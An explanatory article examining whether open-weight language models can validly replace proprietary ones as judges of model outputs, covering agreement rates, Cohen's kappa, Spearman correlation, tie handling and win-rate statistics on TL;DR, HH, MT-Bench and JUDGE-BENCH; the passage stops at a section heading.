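# Open-weight language models as judges in place of proprietary ones: how valid are their verdicts?

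## What a model judge does and what a valid substitute would have to show

A model judge is a language model that grades the output of other language models. Researchers use one when a task, such as summarizing or giving advice, has no single right answer that a program could check, and when paying people to read thousands of outputs would be too expensive or slow. The judge is usually a proprietary model such as GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude or Gemini, which its developer runs on its own servers and charges for by the request. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run the model on their own hardware. Whether a large open-weight model can do the same grading is an empirical question, at least for models trained to follow instructions generally rather than specifically to judge. The answer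 depends a good deal on what "the same grading" means.

### The prompt and the verdict

Using a language model as a judge takes only a prompt and a short program. The prompt contains instructions, the original request and the output to grade, and the program searches the model's reply for the verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) printed their full prompts in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and these follow the usual pattern. They tell the model to act as an impartial judge, consider things like helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the length and order of the answers, and explain itself briefly before deciding. The model must then give its verdict as a letter in double square brackets, which is the only part of the reply the program uses. A means the first answer is better, B means the second is, and C means a tie.

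In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs and names the better one. A system's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In direct scoring, the judge sees one output and rates it on a fixed scale, which runs from 1 to 10 in the prompts of Zheng and colleagues. Direct scoring scales better because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 36 for nine systems to 190 for twenty. Pairwise comparison is better at picking up small differences. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to change more than relative verdicts when the judge model changes. After a substitution, a 7 may not mean what it did before, so old and new scores may not be comparable.

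Pairwise judges have their own weakness, position bias, which is a tendency to favour an output because of where it appears in the prompt. The common remedy is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, which doubles the number of calls. An output wins only if the judge picks it both times, and any other result counts as a tie.

A substitute also has to produce a verdict that the program can read. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 open and proprietary models with human annotations on 20 datasets, and replaced each invalid reply with a random draw from the possible answers. This keeps the number of items equal, but it moves the score of a model that often gets the format wrong towards chance level. Current proprietary models rarely have this problem. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) collected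 10,000 replies from each of five proprietary judges and found at most four unreadable ones per judge, though Claude Opus 5.5 refused 76 requests.

### How GPT-4 became the standard judge

People use proprietary judges in large part because of one result from 2023. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from writing to maths, and collected answers from six models. They had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare the answers. They measured the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater on 85% of items, and two human raters agreed on 81%.

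Both figures leave out ties. The 85% is based on 859 of 1,343 votes. When ties are included, and GPT-4's order-dependent verdicts are counted as ties, its agreement with people falls to 66%, compared with 63% between people. Leaving out ties also makes weaker judges look better. Zheng and colleagues ran a second test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. Without ties, GPT-3.5 agreed with users 83% of the time and GPT-4 87%. With ties, the gap widened to 54% against 64%, because GPT-3.5 gave far fewer firm verdicts. A claim that an open model "agrees 85% of the time" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted.

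The study had other limits. Agreement rose from about 70% for pairs of models close in quality to nearly 100% for pairs far apart, and the models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no fine-tuning for chat. Most researchers now compare systems that are much closer in quality. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had emphasised helpfulness, largely neglected safety, and combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single verdict. The eight question categories did not include summarisation. The only open-weight judge they tested was a small one, Vicuna-13B, in a preliminary trial.

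By 2026 a score near 85% on MT-Bench no longer set a judge apart. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on it, and all of them agreed with the human verdicts on 79% to 85% of the items that people had not called a tie. The open-weight Llama 3.3 70B reached 84.1% and GPT-4o 83.2%. Scores this close are weak evidence of which judge is better, and they do not settle whether an open-weight judge can replace a proprietary one.

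### Why people want a substitute

Price is the obvious reason to use an open-weight judge, but it is a weaker reason than it looks because some proprietary models cost no more. In the price list that Norman and colleagues compiled in April 2026, a million input tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.00 with Claude Opus 4.6, $2.50 with GPT-4o, $0.90 with Llama 3.3 70B and $0.15 with GPT-oss 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A study with 10,000 comparisons, each run in both orders at 1,500 tokens a prompt, would use 30 million input tokens, which would cost $150 with Opus, $75 with GPT-4o, $27 with Llama and $4.50 with GPT-oss. But the proprietary GPT-4o-mini also cost $0.15 per million, and the strongest open models are not cheap. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. According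 to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), this was the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

Privacy is a firmer reason to use an open-weight judge. A proprietary judge requires sending every text under evaluation to another company's servers, on that company's terms. For Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data. A team with patient records or unpublished exam questions may be unable to accept that, however little the judge costs.

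Reproducibility is another concern with closed models. Bavaresco and colleagues warned that they "may be retrained or retired at any time", after which nobody can repeat the evaluation or add a new system to it on equal terms. Zheng and colleagues gave a similar caution about their own sample judgments, which came from a dated version of GPT-4.

Access to a proprietary judge can also end suddenly. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026. On June 12 it received a US government order restricting access, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order, which Fortune (2026) traced to the Commerce Department, used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the model, inside and outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. The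 government lifted the controls on June 30 and access returned on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anyone who had picked Fable 5 as a judge went without it for nearly three weeks. Older Claude models such as Opus 4.8 still worked, but using one would also have meant changing the judge.

A copy of an open model on a team's own machines has no such switch. A rented copy gives less protection, but many teams rent because they don't own enough hardware to run the largest open models. Han and Kim planned to include an open-weight judge in their study but dropped it because they did not open another hosting account.

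General capability is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had an index score that a publicly available proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, the lag was 177 days. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so the best open models passed it long ago on this kind of measure, though neither index tests judging.

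### Kappa and Spearman correlation

Two judges can agree often without either of them paying much attention to the outputs. Suppose they agree on 85% of pairs and each picks the first output 80% of the time. They may share a position bias, or the first output may mostly come from the stronger system. If their choices had nothing else in common, both would pick the first output in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both would pick the second in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They would agree on 68% of pairs by chance alone. Cohen's kappa expresses how much of the remaining room the two judges have filled:

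κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If each judge had picked the first output half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

Kappa can mislead in the other direction as well. If two judges agree on 92% of pairs and each picks the first output 95% of the time, kappa is only 0.16, because the sample has almost no pairs that test whether they can recognize a better second output. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of how judges handle ties, leaves kappa out of its validation results for this reason. It is sensible to report the agreement rate, kappa and the split of verdicts together.

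On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found an agreement rate of 83.2% and a kappa of 0.45 for GPT-4o, and 84.5% and 0.49 for the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2. These gaps are more likely to arise because the agreement rate excludes human ties, which the kappa seems to include, than because the benchmark's labels are balanced, as the researchers suggest. They think balanced labels raise chance agreement, but the arithmetic above shows that balance lowers it. Smaller gaps are normal. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a dataset with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. These figures imply chance agreement of about 51%, roughly what two evenly used labels produce.

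For scores on a scale the usual measure is the Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares how two raters order the same items. One ranks the items by each rater's scores and takes the difference d between the two ranks of each item. With n items and no tied ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the scores. A judge that scores every summary two points lower than another judge still has a correlation of 1 with it, which is fine for a ranking but useless if the team has a pass mark. The correlation can also be high when the judges disagree about the winner. If two judges rank nine systems identically except that they swap the top two, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/720, or 0.98.

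### Three claims that often run together

When researchers report that an open model can replace GPT-4o as a judge, they may mean that it gives the same verdict on each item, ranks the competing systems in the same order, or agrees with people. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

A substitute judge can agree with a proprietary one on most items and still rank two systems differently, because the ranking depends on whether the disagreements favor one system, which the agreement rate doesn't measure. If the proprietary judge gives system X 52 wins out of 100 against system Y, a substitute that agrees on 96 items but gives the other four to Y makes Y the winner. If X instead had 70 wins and the substitute reversed 30% of the verdicts at random, X would still win, with about 58.

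Han and Kim measured agreement with human votes on individual comparisons and on system rankings, using the same data. Five proprietary judges compared answers in 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles between nine systems, each with a vote from the user. Every judge agreed poorly with the voters on individual battles, with kappas from 0.05 to 0.30, partly because a single user's vote is a noisy standard. Yet the rankings from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correlated at 0.97 with the human ranking, while Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model, reached 0.78 and GPT-6 Luna only 0.22. Proprietary judges therefore don't set a single standard for open models to meet, and exchanging one proprietary judge for another can also reorder the systems.

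In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks at the level of a magistrate, four proprietary judges ranked the models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.98, where 1 means that every judge gave the same order. Such numbers call for some caution. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out for search engines that a high rank correlation is easier to get with many systems of very different quality, and that it may hide a judge's inability to separate the top few. The same caution applies to AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark with a model as judge. Wolfe, in *Using LLMs for Evaluation*, gives its Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena as 0.98, which measures agreement on the order of systems and does not show that any single verdict is correct.

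Judges that agree with each other may still disagree with people, because judges can share a mistake. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve models judged the same battles. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. An open model that copied a proprietary judge perfectly would have all the same disagreements with people. Agreement also depends on which people do the rating. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores with two sets of human ratings for the same 1,600 summaries. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with three experts and between 0.03 and 0.07 with five crowdworkers.

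What a substitute has to show therefore depends on how it will be used. To score a new entry on a leaderboard that GPT-4o has scored so far, it has to reproduce GPT-4o's verdicts, including the wrong ones. To choose between two versions of a product, it has to rank two close systems correctly, and a high correlation across a wide range of systems is weak evidence that it can. If its verdicts stand in for readers' opinions, it should be compared with those readers, and the test could leave out the proprietary judge.

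A substitute should not have to match a proprietary judge on every verdict, since some proprietary judges do not always repeat their own. Han and Kim had each judge decide about 500 battles three times. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite returned the same verdict all three times on every battle, but GPT-6 Luna did so on only 81%. An open model that disagreed with Luna on 10% of battles would differ from it no more than one run of Luna differs from another.

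## Win rates on Reddit summaries and assistant dialogues

Much of the research that relies on model judges is about preference training. Developers collect pairs of outputs, ask people to mark the better one, and train a language model to write more like the preferred outputs. To show that a new training method works, researchers report how often its outputs beat a baseline. Since 2023, many of them have used the same test, in which GPT-4 compares outputs on two public datasets. Although so many teams run this test, it has produced surprisingly little evidence about open-weight judges.

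### The two datasets and their prompts

The TL;DR dataset consists of posts from Reddit, a discussion site where writers of long posts often add a short summary labelled "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Many of the posts ask for advice. The model has to summarize the post, and a human-written summary serves as the reference. The other dataset, from Anthropic, contains about 170,000 dialogues between a person and an AI assistant. Each ends with two alternative responses and a label for the one that a human annotator preferred. Researchers usually call this dataset HH because it covers both helpfulness and harmlessness.

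*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) made the test familiar. The paper introduced DPO, which trains a model directly on preference pairs, and compared it with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs a separate model to score outputs during training. GPT-4 chose between two summaries of each post, one from the trained model and one from the reference set. For dialogue, it chose between the trained model's response and the one the annotator had preferred. On TL;DR, DPO won about 61% of its comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (a setting for how random the output is).

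The summary prompt asks GPT-4 which summary better covers the most important points without unimportant or irrelevant details, and adds that a good summary is precise and concise. The dialogue prompt asks only which response is more helpful. Both require a one-sentence comparison followed by a single letter, A or B, so neither allows a tie.

The dialogue prompt leaves out harmlessness, one of the two qualities the dataset covers. GPT-4 sometimes considered it anyway. In one example from Rafailov and colleagues, a user asks for a wealthy businessman's home address. The reference response gives some facts about his family, the DPO model refuses, and GPT-4 picks the refusal because of privacy. An open judge with different safety training could interpret "more helpful" differently and reach the opposite verdict without making a mistake.

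GPT-4 also made plain errors. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered nine and then rambled about an invented arithmetic method. GPT-4 judged the reference response, "11", to be the accurate one.

### Order, ties and later versions of the test

Rafailov and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair once, in random order. Later work showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) did this for 100 HH queries, using the same dialogue prompt. Position bias in the judge produces more ties under this rule, but more random wins and losses when each pair is shown once in random order.

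Win rates are hard to compare between papers that count ties differently. In the test by Xu and colleagues, a DPO model had 55 wins, 21 ties and 24 losses against the preferred responses. Its win rate is 55% if only wins count, 65.5% if each tie counts as half a win, and about 70% if ties are left out.

The treatment of ties can also decide whether two judges seem to agree. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) compared GPT-4o with the open-weight Llama 3.3 as judges of generated interviews. Across six match-ups, the two gave the same verdict on between 30.5% and 76.5% of comparisons. When a tie from either judge counted as agreement with any verdict, agreement rose to between 86.5% and 99%. GPT-4o called 32% of the comparisons ties and Llama 17%, so the looser rule removed most of the disagreements.

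Other details have changed as well. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) still uses a GPT-4o version from May 2024 as its judge. It draws 50 items at a time, repeats this five times, and has the judge assess the relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency of summaries. *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (2026) uses an open judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 500 HH prompts in both orders. Its judging prompt covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and describes harmlessness as "strictly required". If this paper's win rates differed from those of an older paper, the new judge would be only one of several possible reasons.

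### The human study of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments against people's on TL;DR. They compared each of three systems, chosen to differ in quality, with PPO at temperature 0, its best setting. The three were DPO, SFT (a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries without preference training), and PPO at temperature 1, where its output is much worse. They tried the concise prompt described above and a simpler one that asked only about the most important points. All figures in the table except the first row are percentages.

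| | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate according to people | 58 | 43 | 17 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47 | 27 | 13 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54 | 32 | 12 |
| GPT-4 (simple) agrees with people | 70 | 77 | 86 |
| GPT-4 (concise) agrees with people | 67 | 79 | 85 |
| People agree with each other | 65 | not measured | 87 |

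GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and later papers rely on this result. The result is modest for the comparison that mattered most, DPO against the best version of PPO, because two people judging it gave the same answer only 65% of the time. That figure comes from at most 150 pairs, so its standard error is about 4 points. The high agreement in the last column comes from a comparison that one side nearly always won. The researchers dropped the roughly 1% of judgments that people marked as ties.

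With the simple prompt, GPT-4 preferred PPO to DPO, but with the concise prompt it preferred DPO, as people did. Rafailov and colleagues had noticed that under the simple prompt GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and they used the concise prompt for their main results. The concise prompt therefore corrects a tendency of one version of GPT-4, from March 2023. An open judge may lack that tendency or have it more strongly, so giving it the same prompt does not ensure a fair test.

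The table also shows that, for DPO, the concise prompt raised GPT-4's win rate from 47% to 54%, closer to the human figure of 58%, while its agreement with people on individual pairs fell slightly, from 70% to 67%. The drop is small enough to be noise, but even a real drop would be compatible with a more accurate win rate, because a judge's errors distort the win rate only if they favour one side.

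Rafailov and colleagues did no such check for dialogue. Xu and colleagues later did one on HH, with four people rating each pair. GPT-4's verdicts matched theirs 60% of the time when comparing PPO with DPO, and 61% when comparing PPO with a version of DPO trained in several rounds. Agreement was lower than on TL;DR, at least partly because ties were now possible. Still, these figures are a weak basis for treating GPT-4's verdicts on HH as ground truth for an open judge.

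### What the open judges were checked against

A direct check of an open judge would measure how often its verdicts match a proprietary judge's on the same pairs. Published checks like this on TL;DR or HH are hard to find for open models with about 70 billion parameters or more. The closest is a comparison of two open judges.

*TokenRatio* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, used both Llama 3 70B Instruct and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 as judges to compare the outputs of six training methods with the preferred responses on 200 held-out HH prompts. The judges agreed on 90.0% of the 1,180 pairs that both gave a verdict on. Their win rates were also similar, for instance 86.2% and 87.5% for DPO, although they ranked the six methods slightly differently.

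Cohen's kappa was only 0.35. The trained models won more than nine times out of ten under either judge, so the judges would have agreed on about 85% of pairs by chance. The 90% agreement mainly shows that the reference responses were easy to beat. The few losses are more informative. The published figures imply that Llama recorded 91 losses and DeepSeek about 106, but only about 40 pairs were losses under both, so most of the losses that one judge recorded were wins under the other.

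On MT-Bench, the same paper's method faced closer competition and ties were common. Llama and a model from the French company Mistral agreed on only 70.6% of 480 comparisons, but kappa was higher, at 0.49. On TL;DR, *TokenRatio* again used Llama and DeepSeek, with 200 posts, but reported only win rates.

Comparing win rates from different papers does not reliably fill the gap, because the judged models differ as well as the judges. In *Self-supervised Preference Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge a Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO on HH, and the model won 68.4% of the time against the preferred responses. The DPO model in *TokenRatio* also started from Llama 3 8B, and its win rates from the two open judges were 18 or 19 points higher. Open judges may favor trained models more than GPT-4 does, but the *TokenRatio* model had a different preference dataset and a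 different starting checkpoint, so its responses may have been better.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) also comes close to comparing the two kinds of judge. It used the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 for one part of its experiments and the proprietary GPT-5-nano for the other, to avoid depending on a single judge. But the human check covered only GPT-5-nano. The researchers could have answered the question with little extra work by also running DeepSeek-V3 on the 200 pairs in that check.

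*Trust or Escalate* (2024) provides less direct evidence. It tested a cascade on TL;DR that started with the open Mistral-7B and passed a pair on to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4-turbo when the current judge was not confident enough. The cascade could reach 80% agreement with people, with Mistral-7B or GPT-3.5 making 75% of the judgments. GPT-4 alone agreed with people less often, but it had to judge every pair, while the cascade could leave some undecided. This suggests that a small open model can replace proprietary judges on some of the easier pairs, but it does not show that a large one can replace them on all pairs.

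*RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for models that score outputs in preference training, includes a comparison over seven sets in which Llama 3 70B Instruct averaged 69.4 and GPT-4 averaged 70.2. On individual sets, the gap ranged from 6.9 points in GPT-4's favour to 6.6 in Llama's, so the averages are close partly because these differences cancel. Even if the two judges scored equally on a set, they might have judged different pairs correctly.

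*Alignment Tampering* (2026), a study of how preference training can amplify a model's biases, measured how often proprietary judges agreed on which output won, corrected for chance. Kappa was 0.77 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 0.71 between GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The 0.35 for Llama and DeepSeek is a poor comparison because the HH verdicts were lopsided. But these figures suggest that an open judge with a kappa of around 0.7 against GPT-4.1 on the same pairs would differ from it about as much as another proprietary judge does.

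### Why matching win rates are weak evidence

Without item-level figures, a reader has only the win rates, which can match even when the judges disagree about most of the pairs. Suppose two judges see the same 100 pairs and each gives the trained model 60 wins. If every pair that one judge counts as a loss is a win for the other, they disagree on 80 pairs and agree only on the 20 that both count as wins.

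Milder cases are easy to find among real judges, whose win rates can nearly match people's even when many of their verdicts differ. In the human check in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, two of the researchers judged 200 HH pairs and arrived at win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%. GPT-5-nano's win rate was 68.5%, or three and six fewer wins than theirs, but it disagreed with each of them on about 50 pairs. The two researchers disagreed with each other on 44, so much of the model's disagreement with them probably reflects how hard the pairs were.

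Xu and colleagues found a similar result. When GPT-4 compared PPO with DPO, it gave PPO 42% wins, 28% ties and 30% losses, while people gave it 45%, 26% and 29%. With those totals, GPT-4 and people could have agreed on up to 97% of the pairs, but they agreed on 60%.

Small samples make a match even less informative. The standard error of a win rate w measured on n independent pairs is

√(w(1 − w) / n)

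For 60 wins out of 100, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. With 200 pairs the standard error is 3.5 points, and with 500 it is 2.2. Li and colleagues reported that their method improved win rates by 2.2 to 5.8 points. A 3-point difference between win rates near 65% would equal two standard errors with about 2,000 pairs for each system if the samples were independent, though fewer may be enough if both systems answer the same prompts.

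Random errors by the judge do not cancel out either. If a system truly deserves to win 60% of its comparisons and the judge gets a quarter of all pairs wrong, regardless of which side should win, then the judge will report

0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.55

The judge credits the system with three quarters of the comparisons it should win and a quarter of those it should lose. With an error rate e and a true win rate w, the reported win rate is e + (1 − 2e)w. Its distance from 50% is 1 − 2e times the true distance, which is half the true distance here. A judge would behave like this if it decided half the pairs correctly and picked whichever output came first on the rest, with the order randomized.

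Because of the shrinkage, more pairs are needed to detect the same improvement. A 60% win rate on 100 pairs is about two standard errors above 50%, while a 55% win rate needs about 400 pairs to reach the same threshold. A free open judge may still be worth using, since running it four times as often could be cheaper than paying for GPT-4. But a team that switches judges and keeps its old sample size may miss a small real improvement.

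Measuring e and correcting for it is risky because the errors are not always symmetric, as the human study by Rafailov and colleagues shows. People gave SFT a win rate of 43% against PPO. Symmetric errors would have moved GPT-4's figure up towards 50%, but with the concise prompt it fell to 32%, although GPT-4 agreed with people on 79% of judgments. An 11-point gap with 21% disagreement means that GPT-4 took a win away from SFT on about 16% of judgments and gave it one on about 5%. GPT-4's win rate for DPO was more accurate, differing from the human figure by just 4 points, even though agreement was only 67%, because the errors were nearly balanced. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared thirteen judge models and likewise found that judges with high percentage agreement could still assign very different scores.

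The rate at which two judges disagree on individual pairs limits how far apart their win rates can be. If they disagree on 10% of pairs, their win rates can differ by at most 10 points, and by the full 10 only if every disagreement favours the same side. Matching win rates limit disagreement much less. Two judges that both give a 50% win rate could disagree on every pair, though the maximum possible disagreement shrinks as the shared win rate approaches 0% or 100%.

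### From agreement with GPT-4 to agreement with people

Even if someone publishes the missing check and finds that an open judge agrees with GPT-4 on 85% of pairs, that would not show that the open judge agrees with people almost as well as GPT-4 does. It might agree with people much less often than GPT-4 does, or more often.

Let a be the rate at which the proprietary judge agrees with people and b the rate at which the substitute agrees with the proprietary judge. All verdicts are two-way, with no ties. The substitute then agrees with people on a pair in two situations. Either both side with the proprietary judge, or both reject its verdict, in which case they must have chosen the same alternative because there is only one. If x is the share of pairs on which both reject it, the substitute's agreement with people is

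a + b − 1 + 2x

The smallest possible x is 0, provided that a and b add up to at least 1. This happens when the substitute departs from the proprietary judge only on pairs that the latter had right. The largest possible x is the smaller of 1 − a and 1 − b, which happens when the departures and the proprietary judge's errors overlap as much as they can. The substitute's agreement with people therefore lies between

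a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|

With a = 0.80 and b = 0.85, the proprietary judge disagrees with people on 20 of every 100 pairs, and the substitute disagrees with the proprietary judge on 15. If those 15 are all among the 80 on which the proprietary judge agrees with people, the substitute agrees with people on only 65 pairs. If all 15 are among the other 20, the substitute agrees with people on 95. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, the substitute's rate of agreement with people is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71.

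There is no strong reason to expect independence. Close pairs are hard for every judge, so the substitute may disagree with the proprietary judge mostly on pairs that judge tends to get wrong, which would raise the figure above 0.71. If the substitute instead repeats the proprietary judge's errors and adds some of its own, the figure will be closer to 0.65.

The limits are just as wide with the human agreement figures from TL;DR. GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of judgments between DPO and the best PPO. A substitute that matched GPT-4 on 90% of them could agree with people on anything from 57% to 77%, or about 64% if its disagreements with GPT-4 were independent of people's. The limits still hold if judges can declare ties, but the 64% figure could then be lower, because a substitute and a person who both disagree with GPT-4 may also disagree with each other.

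A team can narrow this down by asking people to label only the pairs on which the two judges disagree. When the judges agree, they are either both right or both wrong about what people prefer, so those pairs don't help to compare them. With 1,000 pairs and b = 0.85, people would have to label 150. If they side with the open judge on more than half of those, then the open judge agrees with people more often than the proprietary one does on this sample.

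## Open and proprietary judges tested on human-rated summaries and dialogue

Comparisons of open and proprietary judges with human ratings of the same texts are hard to find for TL;DR and HH, but researchers have made them for other summaries and dialogues. In a 2024 study, the best large open models matched human ratings slightly less closely than GPT-4o did. In a December 2026 study, one open model matched them as closely as three proprietary models did, and six other open models did clearly worse.

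### SummEval and Topical-Chat

Both studies include the same two sets of rated texts. For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had people rate 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems had produced from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers read each article and then rated its summaries from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. Relevance is whether the summary contains the important points and little else, and consistency is whether its facts match the article. Fluency is the quality of individual sentences, and coherence is how well they work together. Later studies mostly use the average of the three experts' ratings.

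Topical-Chat is a collection of conversations about given facts. Three annotators rated possible next responses on six qualities. They judged yes or no whether a response was understandable and whether it used the given fact. They rated how natural it was, how well it fit the context and how engaging it was from 1 to 3, and its overall quality from 1 to 5.

People find such ratings difficult. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, used only two of SummEval's four dimensions, coherence and consistency, because annotators had shown almost no agreement in earlier experiments with all four. The 1,600 summaries on which Narayanan's judge matched experts far better than crowdworkers also appear to come from SummEval. A low correlation with human ratings can therefore result from poor ratings as well as from a poor judge.

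### JUDGE-BENCH

Bavaresco and colleagues assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items, ranging from translations to medical advice. Where possible, they prompted each model with the human annotators' instructions. They added a line telling it to answer with one of the permitted options and not to explain. To compare the models' judgments with the humans', they used Cohen's kappa for categories and Spearman correlation for scales.

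GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B are no longer current, so their exact scores matter less than how the researchers obtained them. The table gives the averages and the results for the datasets closest to summarization and dialogue.

| Dataset | Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | Human upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categorical sets | kappa | 0.28 | 0.28 | – |
| All graded sets | Spearman | 0.50 | 0.43 | – |
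| SummEval | Spearman | 0.35 | 0.44 | – |
| NewsRoom (news summaries) | Spearman | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| QAGS (factual consistency of summaries) | kappa | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| DailyDialog | Spearman | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Switchboard | Spearman | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Topical-Chat, graded qualities | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Topical-Chat, yes-or-no qualities | kappa | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.58 |

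GPT-4o had the higher correlation on ten of the fifteen graded sets and Llama on four. But more than four fifths of the total difference comes from six sets: four translation sets, the Switchboard telephone conversations, and the Persona-Chat dialogues. On summaries, Llama matched or beat GPT-4o. DailyDialog, where raters scored how plausible a response was in an everyday conversation, has only 100 items, so its gap of 0.09 could easily be due to chance.

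Llama's lead on SummEval may also come partly from random answers. GPT-4o gave a valid answer for only 87% of the ratings and Llama for 94%, and the researchers replaced the missing answers with random ones. If the random answers had the same average and spread as the valid ones, they would lower each correlation roughly in proportion to their share. The valid answers alone would then have correlated with human ratings at about 0.35 / 0.87 = 0.40 for GPT-4o and 0.44 / 0.94 = 0.47 for Llama. Random answers would lower the correlations more if the valid ones clustered near the top of the scale, and could then explain the entire gap.

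A second run supports this reading. In the main run, proprietary models could write at most 5 tokens and open ones 25. When the researchers let the models reason for up to 1,000 tokens before answering, GPT-4o's correlation on SummEval rose to 0.45 and Llama's to 0.48. But reasoning first did not help consistently across all the datasets.

Replacing invalid answers is still defensible, because a team has to handle the items its judge fails to grade. But a single score then combines bad judgment with bad formatting, and a better prompt may fix the formatting. On a set of medical questions, GPT-4o gave a valid answer only 35% of the time, often because it offered help with the medical problem instead of classifying it. Its kappa of 0.01 on that set mostly reflects how often it did this.

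### The human upper bound

People disagree with each other, so a correlation of 0.59 with their ratings can be close to human performance. For datasets with several annotators, Bavaresco and colleagues estimated how well one person's ratings match the group's. They drew one annotator's rating at random for each item, compared these ratings with all annotators' combined ratings, and averaged the result over 1,000 repetitions. The average was 0.62 on NewsRoom, so both judges did almost as well as a typical annotator there. On DailyDialog and Switchboard, both did clearly worse than a typical annotator.

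The bound is an estimate, and a judge can exceed it. GPT-4o reached 0.78 on a set of recipes where the bound was 0.65, probably because a single annotator's ratings are noisy and a judge's ratings can be closer to the average than most annotators' are.

The bound can also be too generous, because each annotator's own rating is part of the average. If three annotators' ratings were unrelated, each annotator would still correlate at about 1/√3, or 0.58, with the average of the three. The bound of 0.56 for the graded qualities of Topical-Chat is no higher. Agreement on Topical-Chat was indeed close to chance in the same study, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.08 (this measures agreement among several raters, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

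The near-zero kappas on Topical-Chat are therefore weak evidence against either judge. Llama-3.1-8B's result also suggests something odd about the labels. This much smaller model averaged a kappa of 0.57 over the two yes-or-no qualities with a standard deviation of 0.61, which implies about 1.0 on one and 0.14 on the other. A small model is unlikely to agree perfectly with the human labels on a task where GPT-4o is close to chance. More likely, nearly all the labels for that quality are the same, which makes kappa erratic.

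Every model in the study agreed better with non-experts than with experts on graded sets, perhaps because non-experts rely more on surface features. Every model also agreed better with people about human-written text than about machine-generated text, which most researchers use judges to evaluate. The study recommended checking any judge, open or proprietary, against human ratings for the specific task.

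### An early result with more detailed grading

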